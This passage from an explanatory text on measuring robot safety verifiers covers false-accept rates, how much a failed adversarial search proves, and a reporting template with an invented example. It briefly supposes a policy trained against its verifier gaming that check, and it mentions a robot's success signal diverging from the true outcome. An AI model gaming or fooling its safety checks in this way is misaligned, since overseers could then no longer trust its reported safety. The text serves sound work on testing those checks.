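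That last check matters because the labelling rule can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues describe Provael, a robot testing tool that reports how often its unsafe-region rule raises a false alarm when no attack is under way. This happened in 2 of 50 runs for the one policy its developers had measured. Without that baseline, a developer might count some of the rule's mistakes as successes of the search.

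One confirmed false accept is enough reason to fix the verifier, but it doesn't establish the false-accept rate. A thorough search may find one whether the verifier accepts one unsafe action in 50 or one in 100,000. Dividing the number of false accepts found by the number of variants tried doesn't give the rate either, because the program chose the variants for their low scores, and a better search would find more false accepts in the same verifier.

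A search that finds nothing can be strong or weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests of language models, and the arithmetic applies equally to verifiers. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the search finds a mistake if the verifier has a serious flaw, and $q_0$ the chance if it doesn't. After a search that finds nothing, the odds of a serious flaw are multiplied by

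$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of their previous value. If both are 0.9, the odds don't change, even though the search has a high success rate. Passive testing for rare errors is much less informative than the search in the first case. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 tests with no failures only lower the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% to 0.77 of their previous value.

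Developers therefore need to know how well their search works. They can test it on verifiers with known flaws, such as one trained without examples of glass, and on versions with those flaws repaired. This gives rough values for $q_1$ and $q_0$, but only for the kinds of flaw they thought to include.

Examples found by a search shouldn't go into the sample used to estimate the false-accept rate, because they would make the estimate too high. Developers can use some of them to retrain the verifier and keep others to check whether retraining also fixes mistakes that weren't in the retraining data. Afterwards, they need a fresh random sample to estimate the new rate.

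### A reporting template

A false-accept rate means little without the conditions of the test. Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics for robot verifiers, which fit into five entries:

- **Scenes.** Their count of independent runs belongs here, along with the number of scenes, which a reader needs to allow for clustering. Results on a different robot should appear separately.
- **Labels.** They ask for the verifier's agreement with human labels and for the agreement between two people. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) adds a useful precaution. It records the robot's own success signal separately from the true outcome, so that the signal can't serve as its own proof.
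- **Candidate source.** The error rate depends on whether the actions came from a person, a script or the policy itself. If the policy trained against the verifier, developers should report the verifier's errors before and after that training, and how much of the gain in score other verifiers confirm. False accepts found by a search belong here too, listed separately from the rate.
- **Threshold.** If the threshold relies on a probability, the report needs a calibration check near that value.
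- **Interval.** Wan and colleagues ask for each type of error separately, with the number of labels behind it.

A completed report could be as short as this invented one:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenes | 60 kitchens drawn at random from a list of 400 homes, with 10 unsafe and 10 safe actions in each; none used in training or calibration; one type of robot |
| Labels | "Unsafe" means a spill, a breakage or contact above 50 newtons; staged with props; two people labelled 200 actions and agreed on 96%; the verifier's decisions matched the agreed labels on 91% |
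| Candidate source | The policy's own proposals, one per decision; policy not trained against the verifier; a separate search found seven false accepts, all involving clear glass |
| Threshold | Set by the rank rule at a 2% target on 598 unsafe actions from other kitchens, and fixed before the test; score not used as a probability |
| Interval | 11 of 600 unsafe actions accepted: 1.8%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 5.3%; 90 of 600 safe actions refused: 15%, with an interval of about 10% to 21%; both assume a within-kitchen correlation of 0.3 |
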